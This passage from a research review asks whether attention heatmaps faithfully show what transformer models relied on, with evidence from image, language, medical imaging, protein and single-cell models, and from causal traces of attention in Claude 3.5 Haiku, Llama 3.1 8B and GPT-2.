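| Method | Rank correlation | Drop after removing the top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
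| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Averaged attention performs closer to random scores than to gradients on both measures. The random scores' rank correlation of 0.31 is strange, since unrelated scores should average about zero. Perhaps Kang and colleagues added up random numbers for the patches in each region, which would give larger regions higher scores. Removing larger regions would probably also have larger effects. Whatever the cause, this high random baseline makes a correlation of 0.40 much less impressive.

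This comparison includes the kind of method Bastings and Filippova had in mind, and the learned coefficients are only about as accurate. AttnLRP and TAM also need no ablations for training. Bastings and Filippova's challenge therefore still seems right about accuracy. However, the learned coefficients are 79 to 117 times as fast as the three alternatives, which matters if users want to watch the explanation while the model reasons.

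The coefficients also transferred less well than in the text experiments. An estimator trained only on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for one trained on documents. Training on a mixture of all five tasks raised this to 0.74. Heads whose attention weights predict the effect of removing an input well for geometry diagrams apparently don't always do so for pages of text.

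Kang and colleagues took their training features only from examples that the model had answered correctly. When the model's reasoning went wrong, the predicted effects matched the actual effects less well from about a fifth of the way through the reasoning. They suggest using this mismatch as an early warning of failure, although measuring it requires real ablations. The mismatch also means that the explanations are worse in the cases a developer most wants to investigate.

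### A large effect with almost no attention

The learned methods combine hundreds of heads, whereas someone who looks at a single head can miss the most influential input. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) gives an example from number theory. Konda trained a small two-layer transformer to classify elliptic curves, a type of equation, by their rank. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational solutions, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The model receives the first 128 numbers of a sequence computed from the curve and is right about 99 per cent of the time.

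Konda measured each position's effect by activation patching. He ran the model on a curve of rank 0 and a curve of rank 1, then copied the internal vector at one position from the first run into the second. The effect is the share of the gap between the two outputs that this closes, averaged over 200 pairs of curves. The attention weights below come from one of the four heads in the first layer:

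| Position in the sequence | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31, which has the largest effect, gets almost no attention in this head, and position 11, which gets the most attention of those listed, is not among the ten most influential. But position 31 can only have affected the answer through attention, because the model classifies the curve from the vector at a separate position. Either another head moved the information, or this head moved it with a small weight and a long value vector.

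The patching effects are also puzzling. Konda found that the neuron that best separates the two classes weights the prime positions almost exactly in proportion to log(p)/p, as a known formula does. Position 11 should therefore count almost twice as much as position 31 (0.218 versus 0.111). A patch's effect also depends on how far the two curves differ at that position, which may explain part of the mismatch between the patching effects and these weights. We therefore can't yet conclude that patching is right about position 11 and attention is wrong.

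Attention better predicted the broad pattern of patching effects. Konda trained 50 copies of the model, and 198 of their 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to composite ones. Seven of the ten positions with the largest patching effects are also prime.

### Attended words and influential words

Results for language models are mixed. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) looked for prompt words that mislead a model, hoping that suppressing them would improve its answers. As a baseline, they suppressed the 5 per cent of prompt tokens that received the most attention from the model's response. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 78.5 to 67.9 per cent in Gemma-3-27B and by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points in the other three models. Suppressing the least attended 5 per cent changed average accuracy by −1.3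 to +1.2 points.

Attention was a poor way to improve the answers, but this is some evidence that it identifies words the models use, because accuracy should fall when a model loses words it needs. Jiang and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

Their other results show how much averaged attention can miss. They deleted each prompt word in turn, measured how much the probability of the original response changed, and suppressed the single word with the largest effect. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on two sets of mathematics problems:

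| Model and problems | Nothing suppressed | Most attended 5% suppressed | Most influential word suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 72.3 | 72.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, AQUA-RAT | 69.7 | 68.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | 86.5 | 87.2 | 67.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, AQUA-RAT | 65.4 | 65.0 | 60.2 |

On GSM8K, suppressing the most attended 5 per cent of tokens did not hurt performance, but suppressing a single well-chosen word hurt it badly. Jiang and colleagues think the influential word is often a number that the calculation needs. Some of the most attended tokens may be attention sinks and punctuation.

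Sinks could also affect the results in another way. Jiang and colleagues suppress a token by setting its key and value vectors to zero. This makes its attention score zero, so the softmax still gives it some weight, but perhaps much less than before. If the top 5 per cent included a sink, suppressing it would change the output strength of every head that relied on it. Some of the large drop in Gemma-3-27B may therefore be unrelated to the content of the suppressed words.

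In Qwen-3.5-4B, words whose removal changed the model's most likely next word received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, depending on the data set, while other words received at most 0.75 times the average. High attention does seem to indicate influential words here, but it can't show whether the answer needs a word or the word has an effect for no good reason. In one case, removing an "and" that came 17 words earlier changed the most likely next word from "complete" to "significant". A heatmap that highlighted "and" would be faithful to that dependence, but few readers would find it plausible.

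### How much of the pattern belongs to the text?

If attention predicts which words are influential, this may be due to the text as much as the model. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 language models on 850 documents. For each token, they averaged the attention it received over all heads and output positions, multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector as Kobayashi and colleagues do. After they corrected for position in the text, each model's ranking of the tokens had a correlation of 0.87 with the other models' average ranking for the same document, and 0.02 with their ranking for a different document.

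They also checked the ranking for one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, against a gradient-based measure of each token's influence on the model's predictions. The correlation was 0.635 when the ranking included the lengths of the value vectors and 0.534 when it didn't. These results are better than the poor ones for averaged attention on Phi-3.5-mini and on images might suggest. But they concern a token's influence on predictions throughout a document, which is easier to average over heads than its influence on one particular answer.

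Maiorca and colleagues used gradients to measure token influence in four models of Mamba, a type of language model with no attention mechanism, and compared the results with the attention ranking that the other models share. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. They call this evidence narrow because it includes only one transformer for reference. Still, much of the pattern evidently does not require attention. Properties of the words alone, such as their frequency, grammatical role and predictability, predicted the shared ranking with a correlation of 0.52.

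Different models may attend to the same words because their predictions depend on those words. Maiorca and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, models with nearly the same predictions must also have similar patterns of influence.

As a control, heatmap studies could score the inputs with a different model's attention weights. If these weights predict the effects of removing inputs as well as the original model's own weights do, the heatmap may correctly identify important words but contains little information specific to the model being studied. The heatmap would then not be enough for a developer who wants to know whether that model has learned an unusual bias.

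### Problems with removal as the standard

These comparisons treat the effect of removing or changing an input as the correct answer, but that standard has weaknesses. Bastings and Filippova raise the common objection that altered inputs may be unlike the data the model was trained on. This objection applies to AT2's training, because a prompt with about half its context tokens masked is unusual. Masking also rescales the attention weights on the remaining tokens.

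Researchers can check for such artefacts by removing inputs in two different ways. Jiang and colleagues ranked words once by deleting them and once by setting their vectors to zero. With either ranking, the rest of their procedure chose the same word to suppress on 90.3 per cent of GSM8K questions for Qwen-3.5-4B and 92.0 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. This is reassuring for single words, but it doesn't show whether removing half the text at once gives equally stable results.

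AT2 and Kang and colleagues' estimator are tested with the same kind of masking used to train them. Good results therefore show that the coefficients work on new examples, but not that masking measures the right thing. The choice of measure also affects which method does better in the image results, where AttnLRP beats TAM on rank correlation but loses to it on the top-five drop.

Repeated evidence is a more basic problem. Suppose a model reads two passages and gives its answer a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which passages remain:

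| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Both remain | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the first remains | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only the second remains | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither remains | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drop after removing one passage | 0 | 0.8 |
| Score from random removals | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first column shows the "garden" problem from Sandra's story, where one copy of a fact can stand in for the other. Other parts of a model can also compensate for something missing, as a later section explains. So if removing an input has a small effect, that is only weak evidence that the model did not use it.

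Random removals, as in AT2's training, partly solve this. The score in the last row is the average probability with a passage present minus the average without it. When either passage is enough, this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so both passages get credit. When both are necessary, it is 0.5 − 0.1, which is also 0.4. A single score per passage therefore can't distinguish passages that repeat the same fact from passages that each supply half of an argument. HotpotQA questions are supposed to require both passages, but a heatmap would look the same if either one were enough.

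Removing each passage separately and then both together would show the difference. This takes four runs of the model for two passages, including the run on the full text. With ten passages, there are 45 pairs to test and 1,024 possible sets.

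## Do attention maps in medicine and biology show what the model relied on?

In medical imaging, most of the attention maps that researchers have tested are poor guides to what the model relied on. In biology, attention weights often match facts such as which parts of a protein touch each other, but this doesn't show that they explain the model's predictions.

Doctors and biologists often know where the evidence should be. A radiologist can check whether a map highlights the diseased part of a lung, and a biologist can look up a highlighted pair of genes in a database. The significance of a match depends on how often it would happen anyway, so each study's baseline matters as much as its result.

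### An audit of chest X-ray models

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) audited vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They tested the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B, and the medical model MedGemma-4B, both in its original form and in two versions they had trained further. They also tested two image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, to check that a model could pass the tests.

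The first test uses boxes that radiologists drew around the relevant finding in 637 images. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged the attention from the last text token to each image patch over all heads and 11 middle layers, and kept the top tenth of the patches. They then compared coverage for the real boxes with coverage for decoys. For the original MedGemma, coverage was lowest for the real boxes, at 0.037. It was 0.042 for decoys shifted to one side, 0.048 for decoys of random size, and 0.052 for decoys placed far away at random. The result was similar for the two retrained versions and for other choices of layers.

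The second test uses exact outlines of the diseased area in 643 images. No map from a vision-language model had more than 22 per cent of its total value inside the outline. The highest point of the attention map fell inside the outline in 7.2 per cent of cases for the original MedGemma and 42.9 per cent for the fully retrained version. It almost never did for LLaVA-RAD or Qwen3-VL.

The third test measures dependence. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each patch of the image in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared this occlusion map with the attention map:

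| Model | Rank correlation of attention with occlusion | Attention inside the radiologist's box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, some layers retrained | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The attention maps can understate or overstate how much a model relied on the radiologist's box. MedGemma's answers depended on the box more than its attention suggests. Qwen3-VL put a fifth of its attention in the box, which would reassure a radiologist, but hardly any of the occlusion effect came from there. LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time, so a map had very little reliance on the image to explain.

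The negative correlations are small, and on a second set of X-rays MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at 0.053 to 0.061. It is safer to conclude that attention and occlusion were almost unrelated than that attention pointed away from the evidence. Integrated gradients also correlated negatively with the size of the occlusion effect (−0.21 to −0.28), even though they are designed to measure contributions. The occlusion maps may partly explain this, because a grey square on the black background of an X-ray is a conspicuous new object and could change the answer even though the background contained no evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fillings, but none made the correlation positive.

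Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that every vision-language model failed at least one test and that the two classifiers passed all three. The first claim is well supported, but the contrast with the classifiers is less so. The classifiers' maps came from Grad-CAM, a gradient method explained below, and the reported numbers for them cover only the outlines and an additional test that restores the image in the order given by the map. On the outlines, one classifier had 20.9 per cent of its map inside and its hottest point inside in 37.5 per cent of cases, which is no better than the fully retrained MedGemma. In the additional test, DenseNet121 beat a random order by a statistically significant 0.024, but the effects for the vision-language models, which Sadanandan and Behzadan call uniformly small, also reached 0.024.

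The audit also averages attention over heads. Kang and colleagues found that attention predicts the effect of ablation much better when each head has its own learned coefficient. The audit is therefore strong evidence against the heatmaps people usually see, but not against every use of attention weights.

Developers can also check without a heatmap whether a model used the right region. The X-ray model CheXagent does not make the relevant attention weights available, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the effect of covering the radiologist's box with the effect of covering a random area of the same size. On one data set the difference was 0.038, which could easily be chance, and on another it was 0.568. The model apparently relied on the marked region in the second data set but not in the first.

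### How the test removes a region

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that a poor way of removing image patches can hide the differences between good and bad maps. Their transformer classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed patches from most to least highlighted and averaged the model's confidence along the way, so a lower score means a better map. In one version of the test, they replaced the patches with black squares. In another, they blocked attention to the patches, so the model ran as if they were absent.

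| Map | Black squares | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

When black squares cover parts of the image, every map looks about as good as a random one, probably because the squares disrupt the model wherever they are. Blocking attention instead reveals clear differences between the maps. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the top two places, in varying order, with all four removal methods that Poolpol and colleagues tried, although they say the ranking depends strongly on the method.

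Grad-CAM, one of the two leading methods, uses the model's internal activations for each patch rather than its attention weights. It scales the activations by how strongly they affect the score of one diagnosis on average, then adds them up. The other method, gradient attention rollout, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for that diagnosis, then applies ordinary rollout.

Unlike these two, plain attention gives the same map for every diagnosis. To measure how much this matters, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based map over the three diagnoses. Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.336 to 0.475 and gradient attention rollout's rose to 0.409, while the last layer's plain attention scored 0.407. In this test, attention located the generally important patches about as well as the gradient methods did. It did worse before the averaging because its maps don't separate evidence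 for cancer from evidence for something else, which a doctor needs to understand why the model predicted "malignant". The study used a single model, which was right for only 57 per cent of 116 test scans.

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared the same two leading methods on four vision transformers, using photographs of blood cells and ultrasound images of breasts. They report that Grad-CAM did consistently better for every model. Their own deletion scores, where lower is better, contradict this:

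| Model | Blood cells: Grad-CAM | Blood cells: gradient rollout | Ultrasound: Grad-CAM | Ultrasound: gradient rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Gradient rollout did better for ViT and Swin on both sets of images. In the opposite test, which adds the highlighted pixels to an empty image, Grad-CAM did better in six of the eight cases. A hospital therefore can't choose a method based on which one did best on someone else's model.

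Barekatain and Glocker also conclude that DINO is the easiest of the four models to explain, because it has the best scores with Grad-CAM. This doesn't follow without a random baseline for each model, because a model that loses confidence quickly whichever pixels are removed would get a low deletion score with any map.

### Filtering the attention maps

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, defend attention as an explanation, provided that someone first removes the noise. Ordinary rollout averages the heads in each layer, whereas Ayyar and colleagues combine the layers separately for each head. They then keep only entries that satisfy

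entry ≥ mean + K × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the head's own map and K sets how unusual an entry must be. Finally, they add up the filtered maps, giving more weight to heads with a larger maximum.

On photographs of Mexican buildings, filtering improved the deletion score from 0.345 to 0.323 and the insertion score, where higher is better, from 0.848 to 0.867. On everyday scenes, both scores changed by only 0.001. A version that also uses gradients had a deletion score of 0.282 on the buildings, the best of the seven methods compared. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this version scored 8.33 on a combined measure of faithfulness, second to AttnLRP's 8.69.

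Filtering made a larger difference to how well the maps matched where people looked. Agreement on the buildings rose from 0.702 to 0.773, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ayyar and colleagues value this agreement for its own sake and are right to report it separately from faithfulness. They did not test medical images, where the relevant region may be small and faint. A filter that keeps only unusually large weights could not recover such a region if the model gave it little attention.

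### Protein contacts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds so that residues far apart in the chain can touch. A protein language model learns from the sequences alone, usually by predicting residues hidden from it. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) examined five such models and found that the heads that best matched contacts put 44.5 to 63.2 per cent of their attention on pairs of residues in contact. This is far above chance, since only 1.3 per cent of all pairs are in contact.

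Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, compared attention with a harder baseline, the Categorical Jacobian, which replaces each residue with each of the 19 alternatives and records how the model's predictions at all other positions change. Thorstenson used ten proteins with known structures to find the attention heads that best matched the proteins' contacts, then averaged them. For ESM-2, a widely used protein model with 650 million parameters, this average was 9 percentage points more precise than the Jacobian on 29 proteins unlike those in the model's training data.

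Both methods were 30 to 36 points less precise on these proteins than on an older benchmark. Some of the earlier success may have come from proteins resembling the training data, though Thorstenson notes that the new proteins may also be harder.

This result favors attention for a biologist who wants to know the protein's structure. But the Jacobian comes much closer to testing what the model relied on, because it measures how the predictions respond to changes in the input. The attention map matched the real contacts better than the Jacobian did, so a map's accuracy about the protein is a poor measure of its accuracy about the model. Thorstenson also chose the heads because they matched contacts, not because the model's predictions relied on them.

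Even a correct contact map does not show how the model found the contacts. Older methods, such as Potts models, compare many related proteins to identify positions that changed together during evolution, because a mutation at one end of a contact often requires another at the other end. Many researchers believe that protein language models have learned to use the same signal. In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested this by consistently renaming the amino acids, as in a letter cipher. Positions that changed together still do after the renaming, and they proved that the older methods must return the same contacts.

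The language models did not. ESM-2 kept 1.5 per cent of its original predicted contacts when all twenty amino acids were renamed at random, and 65.5 per cent when the renaming only exchanged chemically similar amino acids. MSA Transformer, which like the classical methods reads a set of related proteins, kept 14.7 per cent after random renaming. These models evidently rely on which amino acids are present, as well as on any pattern of joint change.

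ESM-2 may lose contacts simply because renaming amino acids makes a protein sequence improbable under the model. Batra and Keluskar reply that renaming more than six amino acids made the sequences no more improbable, yet the share of contacts the model kept fell from 35.4 per cent with six renamed to 1.5 per cent with all twenty renamed. This is a fair reply, but the experiment rules out only a process that ignores the identity of amino acids, so the model could still use joint changes that it learned for particular ones. The experiment also obtained the contacts mainly by substituting residues, so it does not test attention maps directly. But if a correct contact map can come from a process very different from the one researchers assumed, a correct attention map could too.

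### Attention as evidence of gene regulation

Single-cell models treat a cell as a text whose tokens are genes, each with its measured activity. Researchers often read a large attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. For example, *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* checks how many of the 20 genes ranked highest by attention in the model scGPT are known targets of one transcription factor, a protein that controls the activity of other genes.

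Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, separates two questions that such comparisons tend to mix: whether attention identifies known regulatory pairs, and whether it predicts which genes will change when an experimenter suppresses a particular gene. The scores below are for the second question, using Geneformer, another single-cell model, in two types of human cell. Each is the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

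| Used to rank the genes | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the suppressed gene | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the suppressed gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much each gene's activity varies | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple properties of each gene | 0.895 | 0.942 |

Ranking genes by variability takes no account of which gene the experimenter suppressed, yet it beats attention because some genes change easily after almost any intervention. Adding attention to the three simple properties changed the score by −0.0004 in K562 cells and 0.0001 in RPE1 cells. Someone who compared a score of 0.70 to 0.75 only with chance would see it as respectable evidence of regulation.

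Attention did somewhat better on known regulatory pairs. For nine transcription factors with enough known targets, the average scores in two late layers were 0.654 and 0.672, and all nine factors scored above 0.5. But in a broader comparison, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 after Kendiukhov adjusted for how active and variable the genes were. An earlier version of the study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), concluded that attention between pairs of genes contained no regulatory information beyond what such properties provide. The journal version limits this conclusion to predicting the effects of suppressing a gene, which fits the evidence better.

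Kendiukhov also ablated the heads that best matched known regulatory pairs. Removing the top 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads lowered the score in K562 cells only from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov infers that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones. But 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13, and if the scores after removal also came from that layer, removing heads in later layers could not have affected them. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same. Since the match with known regulation is strongest in late layers, many of the 50 heads may have been unable to affect the score. In a separate experiment on scGPT, which avoids some of this doubt, removing the top 20 heads had about the same effect as removing 20 random ones.

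Other work confirms that the result depends largely on the baseline and the choice of attention heads. In *scPRINT*, Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) built a model specifically to infer gene networks from attention and compared it with GENIE3, an older method that predicts each gene's activity from that of the others. On a database of published interactions, scPRINT recovered 67 per cent more connections than GENIE3. On experiments that disabled genes one by one, GENIE3 did better, unless Kalfon and colleagues chose the heads using part of the correct answers. Heads chosen to match the database did not help with these experiments, so no single set of heads represented "regulation".

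The data itself is an even simpler baseline. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026) found biologically meaningful links between transcription factors and genes in measurements of gene activity, without any large model. A plausible network in the attention weights may therefore contain little more than the model's input does.

A model can also predict well without attention that resembles known gene regulation. *Integrating gene regulatory priors into Transformer attention with scTransformer* (2026) compares a model that can attend only along known regulatory links with an unrestricted one. The restricted model's attention fits the biology of different cell types much better, though the restriction guarantees some of that fit regardless of what the model relies on. The two models classify cells about equally well.

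The same problem can arise in models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein, where developers can compare the weights between the drug's atoms and the protein's residues with a known binding site. Suppose the site contains 20 of a protein's 400 residues, and 6 of the 10 highest-weighted residues belong to it, compared with an average of 0.5 if residues were chosen at random. If the model highlights the same residues for every drug, including those that don't bind, the map shows where drugs tend to bind but doesn't explain why this drug should. The map for a different drug is therefore a better baseline than random choice.

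### Why a match raises trust

An expert who sees a heatmap in the right place has reason to trust the model more only if the map would probably have looked different had the model relied on something else. Suppose a radiologist thinks it equally likely that a model diagnosed an enlarged heart from the heart itself or from a hospital label in the corner. If the model used the heart, the map highlights the heart 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how likely it is that the model used the heart, once the radiologist has seen the map highlight it:

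| How often the map highlights the heart when the model used the label | Probability that the model used the heart |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% |
| 80% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53% |
| 90% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 50% |

The picture is the same in all three cases. The heart is large and central, so a map could easily highlight it for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, and the radiologist cannot estimate from one image how often this happens. Researchers can estimate it using shifted boxes, random rankings or maps for other drugs.

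In one malignant case from the breast MRI study, all the maps that Poolpol and colleagues made for that specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion, so a doctor would probably have accepted any of them. Averaged over the test scans, however, their deletion scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.447, compared with 0.512 for random ranking. Grad-CAM tied for the best score, although its map was more diffuse than the others. Poolpol and colleagues also cite Wollek and colleagues, who found that radiologists considered attention maps useful, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, usefulness is not a test of faithfulness.

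Experts may also read more into a map than it shows. Barekatain and Glocker describe a model that called a benign breast lesion malignant with 79 per cent confidence, while Grad-CAM highlighted the centre of the lesion. They suggest the model focused on features associated with cancer, such as asymmetry or irregular margins. They may be right, but the map shows only a location, and brightness, texture or size could have produced the same highlight. A doctor who saw the same map next to the correct answer, "benign", would probably have found it just as convincing.

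## What does a causal account add to the statement that the model attended to a token?

A causal account adds the reason a head attended to the token, what information the head moved from that token, and evidence that the answer depended on that information. Researchers have traced only a few predictions in this much detail, and their accounts have gaps. But they can use such an account to predict what will happen if someone changes a particular part of the computation, which they can't do with a heatmap.

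### Why a head attends, and what it moves

An attention head's query and key matrices (the query-key circuit) determine how it distributes its weight across tokens, and its value and output matrices (the output-value circuit) determine what it adds to the vector at the current position. A large weight doesn't show which property of the token produced the match, and it gives no information about the output-value circuit.

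A head can attend to a token because of one property and move information about a quite different one. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, give the example of an output that signals that the previous word is an adjective. The head attends to that word because of its position and moves information about its meaning.

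*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduces an interactive tool for inspecting attention heads. In one example, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku is processing verse, and at the word "gleam" one of its heads attends to the line break after "dream". It does so because a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break that follows the same sound. The head then moves information about the line break to "gleam", which makes the model more likely to end the line there. The attention weight alone would not show that rhyme is involved.

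### Why the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers at Anthropic had traced this answer back to the "Sally" in the prompt, treating the attention weights as fixed. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say this amounts to saying that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which is "not a useful explanation". They want to know why the model attended to that token rather than another.

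They first use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few features. The attention score before the softmax is a dot product of a query and a key, and each of these is a linear function of the vector at its position. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the features at the attending position, and g₁, g₂ and so on are those at the attended position, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

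score = (Σᵢ fᵢ)ᵀ W (Σⱼ gⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ fᵢᵀ W gⱼ

Here W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each vector also has a constant part and an error that the features don't capture, and both enter the sum.

The following numbers are invented, for a version of the text that also mentions a friend called Tom:

| | "Sally" | "Tom" | "visiting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match on names in general | 2 | 2 | 0 |
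| Match on names of aunts and uncles | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention score | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Weight after removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |

Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku combine these two matches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, they selected the heads that carried most of the connection, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the total, and weakened the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only where these heads compute their attention scores. The name itself was still available to copy, but the model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

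This test is more informative than deleting "Sally". Deletion would also have changed the answer, but it would have removed both the name and the property that attracted the attention.

Nothing in the name "Sally" indicates an aunt, so the aunt feature there must have come from another token. Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it. These heads match a first name with a title that precedes names, and write a feature at "Sally" that records the previous word. The later heads can then find "Sally" from the second "Aunt". Researchers call this two-step pattern induction. It lets a model that has seen A followed by B predict B when A occurs again.

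A single prompt can involve several such matches. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends in "Aunt Mary", the heads match both on "Mary" and on the names of aunts and uncles, and the two matches contribute independently. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic oversimplification.

### One attended word, opposite answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, attention heads carry information from "banana" to the colour word, but some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't. A heatmap averaged over heads could therefore highlight "banana" whichever answer the model gives.

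Kamath and colleagues changed the input to these heads' queries for the question about yellow, weakening a feature for yellow and strengthening one for red. The heads that respond to a fitting colour attended less to "banana", the others attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The heads seem to check the match directly. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

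They also asked the model in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that contributed to the answer "B" attended to the tokens of that option because those tokens had "correct answer" features. The constant part of the query favours such tokens, and a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question adds to this. Weakening the "correct answer" features on B, and strengthening them on A or C, supported this account.

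The causal account explains how the model finds the letter B once it has marked 1945 as correct, but explains much less about how the model recognises 1945 as correct. Features for the year and for the end of the war seem to combine, but Kamath and colleagues could not trace them further because the error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

### What the score leaves out

The sum over features explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at all other positions. If Tom were an uncle in the example above, his score would rise to 5 and the weight on "Sally" would fall from 0.946 to 0.498, even though the score for "Sally" and its explanation would stay the same. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method can expand the score at every position, but they have to search the results by hand for the ones that matter for the weight.

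Such competition may be common. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a rule that favours "English" after a Canadian city and the word "speaks", with an exception for Montreal. Such an exception receives more attention than the ordinary match and pushes the output in the opposite direction. They found exceptions like this for more than a quarter of the features they examined in GPT-2 Small's first attention layer.

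The features also omit position. Many models change queries and keys according to a token's position, so part of the score depends on the distance between tokens. Kamath and colleagues set position aside in the "Sally" example, but they expect it to matter when a text mentions several aunts, because the model should then pick the most recent one.

### Finding the matching property without trained features

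In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for the property behind a match without training an autoencoder. They collect keys that match a query in one property, such as being a fruit, and keys that don't, and balance other properties across the two groups. For each group, they multiply every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of the key and average the products over many examples. They then subtract one table of averages from the other, which cancels what the two groups have in common.

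Suppose the first coordinate of each vector records the property of interest as 1 or −1, and the second records something else. The product of the first coordinates averages 1 for matching keys and −1 for the others, while the product of the second coordinates averages 0.3 in both groups. The difference between the groups is therefore 2 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second. In a real head, the property can lie along any direction, so Lee and colleagues use a standard matrix decomposition to find it.

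Lee and colleagues applied this method to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories needed only one direction. When they swapped two items' coordinates along these five directions, far more attention moved from, say, a fruit to an animal than when they swapped coordinates along five random directions. But not all of the attention moved, so the heads must also use properties that the method did not capture.

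Other heads find the right box after a text such as "the jam is in box Z". Lee and colleagues separated a match on the word "jam" from a match on its place in the list. Swapping either one shifted some of the attention, and swapping both shifted most of it. In one example, the match on place in the list partly favoured the wrong box, but such an error may not be visible in the weights after the softmax.

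The method requires a researcher to know in advance which property to look for. Lee and colleagues measured how far the attention moved, but not whether the model's answer changed. Their results are good evidence about why these heads attend where they do, but not about how much the answer depends on that attention.

### How GPT-2 picks "Mary"

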